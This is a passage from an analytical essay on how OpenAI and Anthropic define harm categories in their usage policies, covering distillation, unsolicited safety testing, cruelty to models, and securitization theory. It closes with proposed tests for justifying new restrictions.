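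OpenAI defined the restriction by competition at least three years before it gave the safety reason, and still does. The wording does have a decent defence, because "substitute" can be read as a rough measure of capability. A model good enough to replace OpenAI's is probably good enough to be dangerous, and OpenAI can't inspect the safeguards of everyone who buys access. OpenAI may be sincere about the safety reason, since models have become much more dangerous since 2023, but that reason supports a different rule from the one it wrote.

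Anthropic lists its rule against training models on Claude's outputs without permission under "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", next to using stolen payment methods and evading bans. This placement suggests fairly clearly that the rule protects Anthropic's own interests. The wording is broader than OpenAI's. Taken literally, it requires a shop to get permission before training a small model on Claude's answers to sort its email, even though the shop doesn't compete with Anthropic.

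Anthropic's threat report is less plain about this, because it lists distillation as one of seven "harm areas" along with biological misuse and conventional weapons. It reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It also describes harm to people outside Anthropic. Competitors used networks of fake accounts that ran partly on stolen cards and credentials. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, including confidential company data. Rules on fraud and privacy already cover these serious wrongs. A company that paid its bills and wrote its own prompts would commit none of them but would still break the rule on distillation.

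The same report mentions that distillation lets a competitor copy a model with a fraction of the time, computing power and money needed to develop one. That is a good reason for a contract to prohibit it. A company that has paid for the research has a fair interest in not helping a competitor make a cheaper copy, and customers can accept this without any view about catastrophic risk.

### Unsolicited safety testing

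OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" under the heading "Protect people". It does not define the phrase or give a reason for the ban. The phrase was already in a copy of the policy from October 2025.

The clause could refer to using ChatGPT to probe somebody else's system, such as a hospital's network, without the owner's consent. A ban on that clearly protects third parties, and Anthropic has a similar one. But the next item on OpenAI's list is "circumventing our safeguards", which suggests OpenAI was thinking at least partly of people who test its own models.

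If so, the rule covers much of the independent evidence about ChatGPT. A literal reader would call McBain and colleagues' questions about suicide and Common Sense Media's tests unsolicited, unless OpenAI asked for them. But the policy's section on training expressly allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits on training. A researcher who wants to run AIR-Bench on a new OpenAI model can't tell from the text whether this is permitted evaluation or forbidden safety testing.

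There are real safety reasons to restrict some unapproved testing. A tester who asks for a nerve agent recipe sends the same message as a poisoner, and poisoners would claim to be testers. Someone who pretends to be a suicidal 15-year-old may take up the time of a reviewer who should be reading a real child's conversation. A tester who publishes a working way around the safeguards before OpenAI can fix it makes it available to everybody. These reasons support rules about dangerous subjects, simulated emergencies and disclosure, but they don't justify restricting harmless tests, such as asking a chatbot about suicide statistics 100 times.

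A drawback of the broader rule is that OpenAI chooses who may look for its faults, when it faces dozens of lawsuits over its safeguards and has an obvious interest in what researchers find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argued that companies' terms and enforcement already discouraged good-faith research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. It argued that the companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute, partly because they were not independent. It asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend accounts for it.

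For ordinary computer security, Anthropic's policy allows people to look for flaws under an authorized bug bounty programme or a published disclosure policy, so researchers can know beforehand what they may do. For Claude, the policy prohibits jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent) without prior authorization. It has no general ban on safety testing, so McBain and colleagues' plain questions would be allowed. But a researcher who wants to find out how easily Claude's safeguards fail must first get permission from Anthropic, which would be embarrassed by the result.

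### Cruelty to models

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company means extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, such as a programmer swearing at Claude for breaking his code, as well as pushback, dark fiction and research on models.

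The rule on cruelty to models is the last item in a section called "Do Not Engage in Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". The other items concern people or animals and cover suicide, eating disorders, intimate images shared without consent, harassment, and the glorification of violence or animal cruelty. Hardly anyone doubts that the victims in those cases can be hurt, whereas Anthropic itself calls the moral status of its models uncertain.

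The rule grew out of a change Anthropic made in August 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company called this exploratory work on "potential model welfare". In tests, Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harm, produced what looked like distress when users pushed it towards abusive material, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Claude was not to end a conversation if the user seemed at risk of hurting themselves or others.

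Those tests show how the model behaves but not whether it feels anything, and Anthropic draws the same distinction. In April 2025, Kyle Fish, who researches AI welfare at the company, put the chance that Claude or another current model was conscious at about 15%. When testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 about itself, it answered 15% to 20%. The agreement adds very little evidence for either estimate, because the model learned to talk about consciousness from people.

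Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes this point further in an essay that Goa quotes. He argues that by training Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, Anthropic trains it to behave as though the uncertainty were real. That is a good argument against relying on what Claude reports about itself. It gives much weaker support to his conclusion that AI systems "do not feel, experience, or suffer", since a model could have been trained to express doubts about its inner life whether or not it had one. He also fears that people may be unable to control a system that believes it has rights. If he is right, the remedy is mostly to change how Anthropic trains Claude, and a rule about users' behaviour is secondary.

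Other critics worry about the rule's effect on users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) cites critics who say the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had human feelings and leaves it unclear how Anthropic will judge borderline cases. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster. The delusions in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied give the worry about users some force. A man who already believes that his chatbot is a suffering prisoner could take Anthropic's rule as confirmation from the people who built it.

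The rule's heading doesn't settle what the rule protects, so we have to look at its details. It may be meant to protect the user's character. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and somebody could think the same about chatbots. Goa reports a related defence from Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, who argues that these systems reflect what people put into them, at scale, and that this is reason enough for the change whether or not they are conscious. But Anthropic cites no evidence that insulting a chatbot makes anyone crueller. A rule meant to improve people would also be unlikely to rely on ending the chat, since the user can open a new one straight away.

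Protecting the product is no more convincing as a reason to prohibit abuse of models. Anthropic may use some conversations to improve later models, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish that an insult permanently changes a deployed model. Rudeness also doesn't reliably make answers worse. In one study EconoTimes describes, impolite prompts often lowered performance, but in another, ChatGPT-4o got 84.8% of questions right with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite.

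The remaining justification, harm to the model, fits the rule's details best. Ending the conversation stops treatment that might be hurting the model. The word "needless" and the exemption for research resemble animal cruelty laws, which commonly forbid unnecessary suffering but allow experiments that serve a purpose. If that is the justification, the rule is a horizontal expansion, and the evidence behind the rules on suicide and harassment does not support it.

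A rule against cruelty to models can be sensible even if it's uncertain that they can suffer. Hardly anyone needs to torment a chatbot for hours with no purpose, so even a small chance of preventing suffering could outweigh what the user loses, as long as the penalty is mild. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the cruelty rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users, and Anthropic describes ending the chat as its main response. But the policy's general terms let the company suspend or close an account for any violation. A 15% guess about consciousness is weak justification for closing an account, because the user may lose years of work, whereas a user whose chat is ended can start another.

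## Securitization theory and how far it fits AI companies

Readers may take Anthropic's rule on cruelty to models more seriously because it appears alongside rules on suicide and harassment. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar effect in government since the late 1980s, which they call *securitization*. Once people come to treat an issue as a threat, measures that would normally need debate seem justified without it.

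The Danish scholar Ole Wæver introduced the idea of securitization in a 1989 working paper. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace it to his doubts that threats exist before anyone names them and that more security is always better. To explain how naming a threat could change anything, he turned to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. A bride, for example, says "I do" to get married. Wæver thought that a leader who calls something a security matter is likewise claiming a special right to deal with it.

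### From a speech to emergency powers

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A *securitizing actor*, such as a politician or a pressure group, tells an *audience* that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, which is whatever the actor wants to protect. The actor says the danger is too urgent for ordinary procedure and asks for extraordinary measures. This is a *securitizing move*, and it succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

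Migration into Europe is a standard case, and Hungary in 2015 illustrates the steps. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, the securitizing actor, argued that large numbers of mostly Muslim migrants endangered the referent object, the Christian culture of Hungary and Europe. In September his government declared a "state of crisis due to mass immigration" in two southern counties. Parliament, the audience whose consent he needed, made crossing the new border fence a crime and let the army use rubber bullets and tear gas at the border. In March 2016 the government extended the declaration to the whole country, then kept renewing it for years although far fewer people were arriving.

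None of these steps depends on whether the migrants were dangerous. Securitization theorists mostly set that question aside and study how people came to believe in the danger and what that belief made possible. They also disagree about how far migration has been securitized across Europe. Some studies that Baele and Thomson review cite border fences and the growth of Frontex, the EU's border agency, as signs that governments have securitized migration. Other studies found that presenting migration in other ways was more successful than presenting it as a threat, or that people accepted the threat only if it suited their ideology.

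### Who has to agree

Buzan and his co-authors wrote little about the audience in the original theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) points out that they never explained how much agreement from the audience is enough or how a researcher would recognize it. A change of policy might be a sign of agreement, but policies change by degrees. There is also usually more than one audience, and each can give a different kind of support. Tony Blair, for example, took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with a formal mandate from Parliament but without the moral support of the public. Balzacq and his co-authors therefore suggest looking for the *enabling audience*, the one whose consent empowers somebody to act.

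Hungarian voters were not the enabling audience. In an October 2016 referendum, 98% of valid votes were against the EU's plan to relocate asylum seekers, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government still kept the powers that Parliament had already given it.

Thierry Balzacq has also argued that a speaker's words have no fixed power, because context affects how people hear them and who seems believable. The history of "AI psychosis" fits this well. Østergaard first warned about chatbots and delusions in August 2023, but OpenAI did not create a category for them then. It announced one in October 2025, after a summer of press reports and a lawsuit over a teenager's death, by which time far more people were ready to believe much the same warning.

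### Security without speeches

Another group of scholars, often called the *Paris School*, studies routine work more than speeches. Didier Bigo, its best-known member, studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. These professionals share methods and meet regularly, and they came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, which Bigo calls a "security continuum". Linking these issues may be sensible, but it makes it harder to see them in other ways, such as seeing asylum as a question of global inequality. The academics and other experts who take part give the work scientific authority.

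Tools matter in this account as much as people. Balzacq found that connecting EU databases extended the reach of security work and turned some officials into security professionals. Basaran showed that states had used ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, though the zones look like exceptional measures. If she is right, researchers who look only for emergency powers will miss much of what securitization does.

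### When is it justified?

Wæver generally preferred *desecuritization*, which means returning an issue to ordinary political bargaining. Claudia Aradau goes further and regards the logic of security as inherently exclusionary and undemocratic. Ken Booth objects that a general preference for desecuritization plays down real insecurity, such as human rights abuses.

The history of HIV/AIDS gives both sides some support. According to Stefan Elbe's research, as summarized by Baele and Thomson, calling an epidemic a security threat can bring attention and money. But it also favours national responses over international cooperation, and moves the work towards military and intelligence bodies that can override patients' civil liberties.

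Rita Floyd thinks each case needs its own judgment. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts ideas from just war theory into eleven criteria. Five concern the decision to securitize:

1. An objective existential threat exists, meaning a danger that is likely enough to destroy the referent object or its essential character.
2. The referent object is morally worth defending because it meets basic human needs.
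3. The actor sincerely intends to protect the referent object it has named.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from that threat.
5. Securitization has a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than the alternatives.

Three concern conduct while the measures last:

6. The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat that prompted them.
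7. The measures are likely to work, risk the least overall harm possible, and do less harm to the referent object than giving them up would.
8. The people carrying out the measures respect the relevant human rights.

The last three concern the end:

9. A just securitization ends when the threat has been neutralized, and an unjust one ends immediately.
10. Ideally, the actor announces the end publicly and withdraws the security language and measures at once.
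11. The people ending it repair relations in ways that suit the context, so that the issue does not flare up again.

In the master's thesis *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Rataj (2022) first objects to how Floyd establishes that a threat from another actor is real. Floyd would examine the adversary's capabilities and intentions, partly by comparing its words with its deeds. But a frightened state and an aggressive one may both buy weapons, and outsiders often can't tell them apart. Capabilities are also hard to measure.

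Rataj also takes up Paul Roe's criticism that Floyd locates what is exceptional about securitization in its outcome and neglects the process. Rataj thinks Floyd's approach blurs the line between securitization and normal politics. Rataj would also judge how the actor spoke, what power the actor held over the audience, and whether the audience had a real part in the decision.

Her first objection matters less for most harm categories, such as eating disorders, because there are no intentions to misread. It applies more to covert influence campaigns, where a company has to infer a stranger's purpose. Even there, uncertainty seems to be a reason to require more evidence before acting, and Floyd's first criterion already allows for that. The objection about process is more serious for AI companies, because a rule could meet all eleven criteria even if nobody outside the company had a chance to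 oppose it.

### AI as a security issue

Most research on the securitization of AI concerns governments. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 speech acts from the United States, including government reports, statements by scientific organizations and experts, and press articles. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", and examined how often the codes occurred and which appeared together. They also sorted the texts using a framework that distinguishes two kinds of securitization from ordinary politics.

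| Kind of argument | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitization | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction |
| Risk-based securitization | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
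| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can manage and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | A 2024 State Department statement on AI |

Government documents differed widely in emphasis. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times, and "militarization" made up 10.67% of its codes, compared with 1.60% in Biden's order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% of the report's codes and 20.32% of the order's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly attribute this to the institutions' different mandates. They also noticed that most threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first administration and most risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few texts to determine whether the change of administration explained the difference.

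Scientific organizations more often presented all of humanity as the referent object, which the theory calls *macrosecuritization*. National and global securitization can support each other, since a state that requires safeguards against AI-designed pathogens for its own protection also protects its neighbours. But a state that mainly fears losing a race to a rival may take fewer precautions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks through normal policymaking is more sustainable than identifying enemies.

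Their categories are sometimes very broad. Even articles that reject talk of catastrophe count as presenting humanity as threatened, because they ask for regulation of other global risks. Critics who call extinction a distraction from present harms would probably not expect to be classed as securitizers.

Governments also use the word "safety" differently. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped the terms that appear around the word in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as part of the infrastructure of society and the state. In their view, the three fail to coordinate because they are regulating different things rather than because their values differ. The two explanations are hard to separate,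 since a government's values may influence what it thinks it is regulating.

Britain shows that security language can also narrow a field. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had earlier counted biased outputs among its "safety-relevant properties". Wæver had worried that the concept of security would expand until it took in the whole social and political agenda. In AI policy, much of that expansion had happened under the term "safety", and British ministers used "security" to reverse it.

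For bias, the change resembles desecuritization. Discrimination law still applies to a biased hiring tool, and people can argue about unrepresentative pictures without a security body deciding the question. But the institute has technical staff and access to leading models, which most equality campaigners lack. Moving a subject out of its remit may return it to democratic debate, or may only leave fewer people able to study it.

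### The "public health emergency" at Chapel Hill

SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that Dalia Hashad told a conference on AI and psychology in October 2026, "We are in a public health emergency." Hashad is chief state affairs officer at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and was a partner of the event. She added that even the companies didn't understand the psychological damage their products could cause. Her referent object was the public's mental health, and she conveyed urgency by calling the situation an emergency.

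The AI Psychological Research Coalition held the conference on 19 and 20 October at the University of North Carolina. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) described AI as a "unique threat" to psychological health when it announced in February that it was joining the coalition, which still had "Harms" in its name. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025), one of the coalition's backers, had addressed a more powerful audience, the US Senate, the year before. His written testimony called it critical to "sound an alarm" about chatbots in toys for infants and toddlers.

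Attendance at Chapel Hill was by invitation. The speakers included Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. Campaigners against social media companies also took part. Many of these people probably needed little persuading, and even their unanimous agreement would have had no legal effect. The US health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which can release money and relax some rules, but Hashad could only ask people to think of the situation as an emergency.

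The measures that followed were ordinary. Participants agreed on seven research areas, from fatalities to child development, and planned shared research infrastructure, coordinated funding and a continually updated literature review. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) calls the result an agenda in its title. Hashad made a securitizing move, and participants may have given her moral support, but nobody suspended normal procedures as a result.

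People can greatly widen the scope of a concern without claiming that there is an emergency. In January 2026, an expert workshop run by a World Health Organization collaborating centre in Delft recommended recognizing the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* presents the recommendation in calm terms, as a request for organizations to "respond proportionately". But the recommendation covered all generative AI, including tools that nobody designed for mental health, so a program for drafting emails would fall within a mental health policy.

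The company rules also came before the speech. In October 2025, a year before Hashad spoke, OpenAI committed to testing every new model for emotional reliance. In the original theory, exceptional measures follow once a speaker has persuaded an audience, but here the measures were already routine when Hashad called for urgency.

### How companies depart from the theory

The company rule that comes closest to fitting securitization theory is OpenAI's plan to alert parents or the authorities about suicidal teenagers. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025, the day of the Senate hearing for which Prinstein wrote his testimony. The referent object was clearly the teenager, and the threat of suicide was existential. The plan also broke with an existing norm, since OpenAI had until then declined to report users who endangered only themselves.

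The audience is harder to identify. Parents and senators could praise or criticize the plan, and Congress could have legislated, but OpenAI didn't need permission from any of them. The enabling audience was presumably its own management. A prime minister usually has to ask for emergency powers, while a company can rewrite its terms at any time. It is also hard to say what would count as an "extraordinary" measure, since few normal procedures limit the company.

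Users can occasionally refuse, as when their protests brought back GPT-4o. But OpenAI had withdrawn that model as part of a product launch, and when users objected to the rerouting of sensitive messages, the company continued it. Customers can also leave for a competitor, but that helps less if the competitor has copied the rule. A large business may negotiate an exception in its contract, but a 15-year-old whose account triggers an alert doesn't have that bargaining power.

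Most harm categories also involve no existential threat. In September 2026, warnings from inside the AI industry revived a debate about whether advanced AI could escape control and threaten human survival, according to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had that kind of claim in mind. A mistaken leaflet about vitamin D or an unkind remark about somebody's body is much less serious, and companies rarely claim otherwise. They can restrict such content without persuading anyone that survival is at stake.

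The risk-based version of securitization theory that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use fits AI companies better. OpenAI's limits on teenagers' questions about firearms, which apply even when a question appears harmless, are a safety margin of the kind this version describes, as is a low threshold for suggesting a crisis line. But if every precaution counts as securitization, then so does a speed limit, and the theory explains little about AI companies in particular. Baele and Thomson report complaints that securitization has become a catch-all concept. The concept has itself expanded horizontally, as scholars added images, emotions and office routines to a theory that began with speeches.

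Desecuritization also fits AI companies only partly. OpenAI came quite close when it released the full version of GPT-2 after withholding it for nine months, because it publicly ended an exceptional measure, as Floyd's tenth criterion requires. Anthropic's loosening of its political rules in September 2025 is a less clear case. Complaints from users contributed to the change, but Anthropic alone decided how much freedom to return and could reverse the decision without asking them. Wæver wanted issues to return to political bargaining, and this change involved very little of it.

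### Routine work or concept creep?

The Paris School avoids several of these problems because it doesn't need a dramatic speech, a consenting audience or a threat to survival. It focuses on the people who write definitions, label conversations and set thresholds, and on the meetings where they learn from each other.

Such meetings are now common. Partnership on AI's *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* describes a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office where Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, mental health institutions and people with experience of self-harm met to develop practices for chatbots. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* describes a workshop for researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts on how to define and categorize chatbot harms. eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health* reports on a meeting where Stanford faculty and representatives of the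 California State Assembly joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI, Google and TikTok to help set shared priorities. A company that later adopts a wider category can truthfully say it consulted experts, but people who want a chatbot to leave them alone probably had little say.

The spread of shared taxonomies resembles Balzacq's connected databases. A clause about legal advice moved from OpenAI's policy into AIR 2024 and then into test prompts, and lost its exception for professional review along the way. No one had to argue in public that general legal information was dangerous. Anthropic's list of "harm areas" puts the copying of its models beside biological misuse, so it looks like a small security continuum.

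Tools may also help explain why the self-harm and misinformation categories developed differently. In 2022, OpenAI had a classifier for self-harm but none for misinformation. It later extended its monitoring from explicit statements about suicide to hints spread over several conversations, while the word "misinformation" disappeared from its usage policy. The Paris School would expect a category to grow where staff already have a tool for finding cases. But two categories are little evidence, and the deaths of teenagers and politicians' attacks on misinformation rules offer a simpler explanation.

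Concept creep describes some of the wording better than securitization theory does. The change from "eating disorders" to "disordered eating" is a clear vertical expansion, as was Anthropic's former clause on unattainable beauty standards. Policy writers read the same articles as everyone else, and may widen a rule because they have sincerely come to see a milder case as harmful.

Neither account predicts the contractions very well. Anthropic dropped "unattainable" beauty standards in November 2026, and OpenAI narrowed its advice rule the same month. The Partnership on AI workshop was also more restrained than the Paris School account might suggest. It chose suicide and self-injury partly because there was strong agreement about the stakes, and didn't begin with loneliness or body image. Lawsuits, customer complaints and the wish to sell a useful product probably explain many revisions without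 securitization theory.

The Paris School seems the better guide to how rules change when harm categories expand, and concept creep to what some of those rules come to include. To separate the two more sharply, researchers could take 10,000 messages that annotators labelled in 2022 and ask comparable people to label them again using the 2022 instructions. If the first group marked 100 messages as self-harm and the new group marks 150, the annotators' own idea of self-harm has probably widened, as concept creep predicts, because the messages and instructions are the same. But if the new group marks about 100 with the old instructions and 150 with the current ones, the expansion came from whoever rewrote the instructions.

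OpenAI published a labelled test set with its 2022 taxonomy, so outsiders could try a rough version using the published definitions. To learn why companies rewrote their labelling guides, they would need internal records: dated versions of the guides, the thresholds in force, and notes from the meetings where staff changed them. If the guides widened soon after staff returned from a workshop or acquired a new classifier, that would favour the Paris School. If they widened at about the same time at companies that shared no experts or taxonomies, concept creep would look more likely. The families suing OpenAI may obtain some of these records before researchers do.

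## Tests that could keep a harm category within its justification

A company doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit before explaining why it widened a harm category. It could publish its reasons with the new rule, and outsiders could then put them through seven tests:

1. The company names the harm and the people who suffer it.
2. It gives evidence that the model's output leads to the harm, and states how much evidence it required.
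3. The rule is clear, has a legitimate aim and restricts no more than it needs to.
4. People with different values could accept the reason for the rule, even if they dislike the result.
5. A label states honestly whether the rule rests on safety, law, commerce or taste.
6. Every widening gets its own justification and a review date.
7. Users can appeal, and people outside the company have a say.

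This list partly overlaps with Floyd's criteria for governments, but it doesn't require a threat to anyone's survival. To see how the tests work, suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from helping people bet on sports.

### A named harm to a named victim

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. In the 1980s the American philosopher Joel Feinberg made this *harm principle* more precise by counting something as a harm only if it set back a person's interests and wronged her. He classed disgust, embarrassment and annoyance as *offence*, which he thought could justify a law only if it was serious, and less readily if people could easily avoid it.

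By this standard, the betting rule protects plausible victims, such as the children of a man who gambles away the rent. A neighbour who finds gambling vulgar isn't a victim, and he isn't offended either, because he never sees the conversation.

The gambler himself is a harder case, because Mill didn't accept a person's own good as a reason to coerce him. But Mill did allow us to pull back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If the man knows the risk, we should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Many users affected by rules on suicide and delusions fit one of these exceptions, but an adult who knows the odds and bets £10 on a match doesn't.

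In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) doubts that the harm principle still decides anything. Campaigners who once argued about morals learned to argue about harm. When fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores, the mayor defended the votes as protecting home values, children and the elderly. New York's mayor justified a crackdown on graffiti and begging by linking minor disorder to murder. Once nearly everyone can point to some real harm, people have to compare harms, and the principle provides no method for doing so. Feinberg himself conceded that legislators must make that comparison with their own "fallible judgment".

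This is a serious problem for AI companies because someone can connect almost any output to some harm, so the first test will rule out very few categories. But Harcourt's examples show why it helps to name the victim. Officials who closed gay bathhouses in the 1980s named a disease and the people who might catch it. The link between graffiti and murder runs through the decisions of many other people, as anyone asked to name the victim of a particular piece of graffiti would soon notice. Naming the people a harm category is meant to protect also tells a company's critics what evidence to ask for.

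### Evidence and a stated threshold

How much evidence a company needs should depend on what the rule costs. Let *p* be the probability that the causal route is real, *H* the harm the rule would prevent if it is, and *C* what users lose because of the rule. The rule is worth having when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H.

Suppose the betting rule would prevent 100 units of harm if chatbots lead people to gamble more. If the company only adds a line about a gambling helpline, users lose perhaps 1 unit, so a 1% probability that chatbots have this effect is enough to justify the rule. If it refuses every question about betting, including those from statisticians and people who want to understand the odds, users might lose 40 units, so the probability must be above 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely. But a company that writes down even a rough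 threshold can't quietly lower it when the evidence turns out to be weak.

Advocates of precaution reply that new harms appear before the evidence does. Østergaard warned about chatbots and delusions before he had any patients to report on, and a company that waited for controlled trials before acting would still not have acted. In the best-known version of this argument, the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage.

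The threshold already allows for most of this, because it permits low-burden measures even when the evidence is weak. The Rio Declaration likewise asks for *cost-effective* measures. Precaution is a much weaker argument for burdensome restrictions, which can themselves do harm. A model that refuses to discuss suicide may leave someone with nobody to talk to, and a cautious company has to count that risk too.

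Public worry about a harm isn't evidence of a causal route either. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, in which 56% worried that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think for themselves ("cognitive dependency"). Only about a fifth of the worried respondents said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future.

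Asking people whether they would miss a chatbot doesn't fully establish whether they depend on it to think. An accountant would miss her spreadsheet program badly but could still add without it, and a student who had stopped thinking for himself might not notice. To test for the harm, researchers could follow students who do and don't use chatbots for a year, then have them all write an essay unaided. A company that created a category for cognitive dependency before anyone had done this would be acting on a popular concern with very little evidence.

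### The test in Article 19

Human rights lawyers have a more developed test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only if it meets three conditions, which Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, sets out for the UN Human Rights Council:

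- *Legality.* The state adopts the rule openly, through regular legal processes, and words it precisely enough that people can tell what it forbids.
- *Legitimacy.* The rule protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- *Necessity and proportionality.* The state demonstrates that the rule is likely to protect that interest and burdens the right as little as possible.

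A ban on "harmful gambling content" would fail the first condition, but a ban on choosing bets for a user who says he is trying to win back his losses would probably pass. To meet the third condition, the company would have to explain why a helpline number or restrictions for minors aren't enough.

The legality condition is difficult for companies that enforce rules through classifiers. A restriction adopted in secret always fails it, and a company comes very close to adopting one when, without announcing it, it lowers the score at which its filter blocks a message. The company can fairly keep the exact score secret to prevent evasion, but it could still publish data on how it enforces its rules and worked examples of borderline cases, as Kaye asks social media companies to do.

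Article 19's legitimacy requirement excludes less than one might expect, because it allows restrictions that protect public morals. A UN committee has cautioned that such restrictions shouldn't derive "exclusively from a single tradition". But a state can still use the article to defend rules that Mill would have rejected, so Article 19 can't replace the first test.

The Covenant binds states, and lawyers disagree about whether companies should follow it. Kaye, the UN's former expert on freedom of expression, thought companies should write its standards into their terms of service. Company rules apply in many countries at once, so no national law fits them. He also expected a principled standard to put a company in a stronger position when a government demands censorship. Under the UN's nonbinding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should already respect human rights.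 Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, observes that human rights law once covered only states and individuals but is now relevant to businesses too.

In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, douek (2021), a sympathetic critic, suspects that social media companies adopted the language of human rights law because it constrains them so little. Nobody can force them to comply, and in the hardest cases the law doesn't settle what they should do. A company can therefore announce that it follows the law, change almost nothing, and gain legitimacy it hasn't earned.

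Some of the law also needs adapting. A company has no national security to protect, as the Dangerous Speech Project points out in its description of Susan Benesch's paper *But Facebook's Not a Country*. But the paper itself explains that the Covenant mostly sets out a process and rarely dictates which speech to restrict. Two companies could both follow it and still have different rules.

American law is unlikely to make the test compulsory. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values conflicts with the First Amendment. So the realistic proposal is for companies to use the test voluntarily and publish how they applied it. Publication also answers part of douek's objection. A company can say "We respect human rights" without committing to anything, but if it lists the milder measures it considered and explains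 why it rejected them, readers can argue with each step.

Kaye was writing about social media posts, and when Facebook deletes a post, its author loses his audience. A chatbot's refusal usually restricts a user less, since he can still write the leaflet that Claude won't write for him. Strict necessity makes most sense when a company closes an account, reports a user to someone else, or withholds information that he can't easily find elsewhere.

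### Reasons that other people could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with deeply different religions and moralities could live under laws they all regard as fair. He answered that on fundamental questions, citizens should justify their use of political power with *public reasons*, meaning reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal citizens. For example, "gambling addicts lose their homes" is a public reason for restricting gambling, even for people who oppose the restriction, while "gambling is a sin" is not, because it persuades only those who share the faith.

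Rawls didn't apply this standard to private associations, which may act on their own beliefs, so a company isn't bound by it. The case for extending it to companies is that a few of them now write rules for more than a billion users. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a related argument about AI in 2020. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) summarizes his view as being that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than look for the true moral theory and program it into machines.

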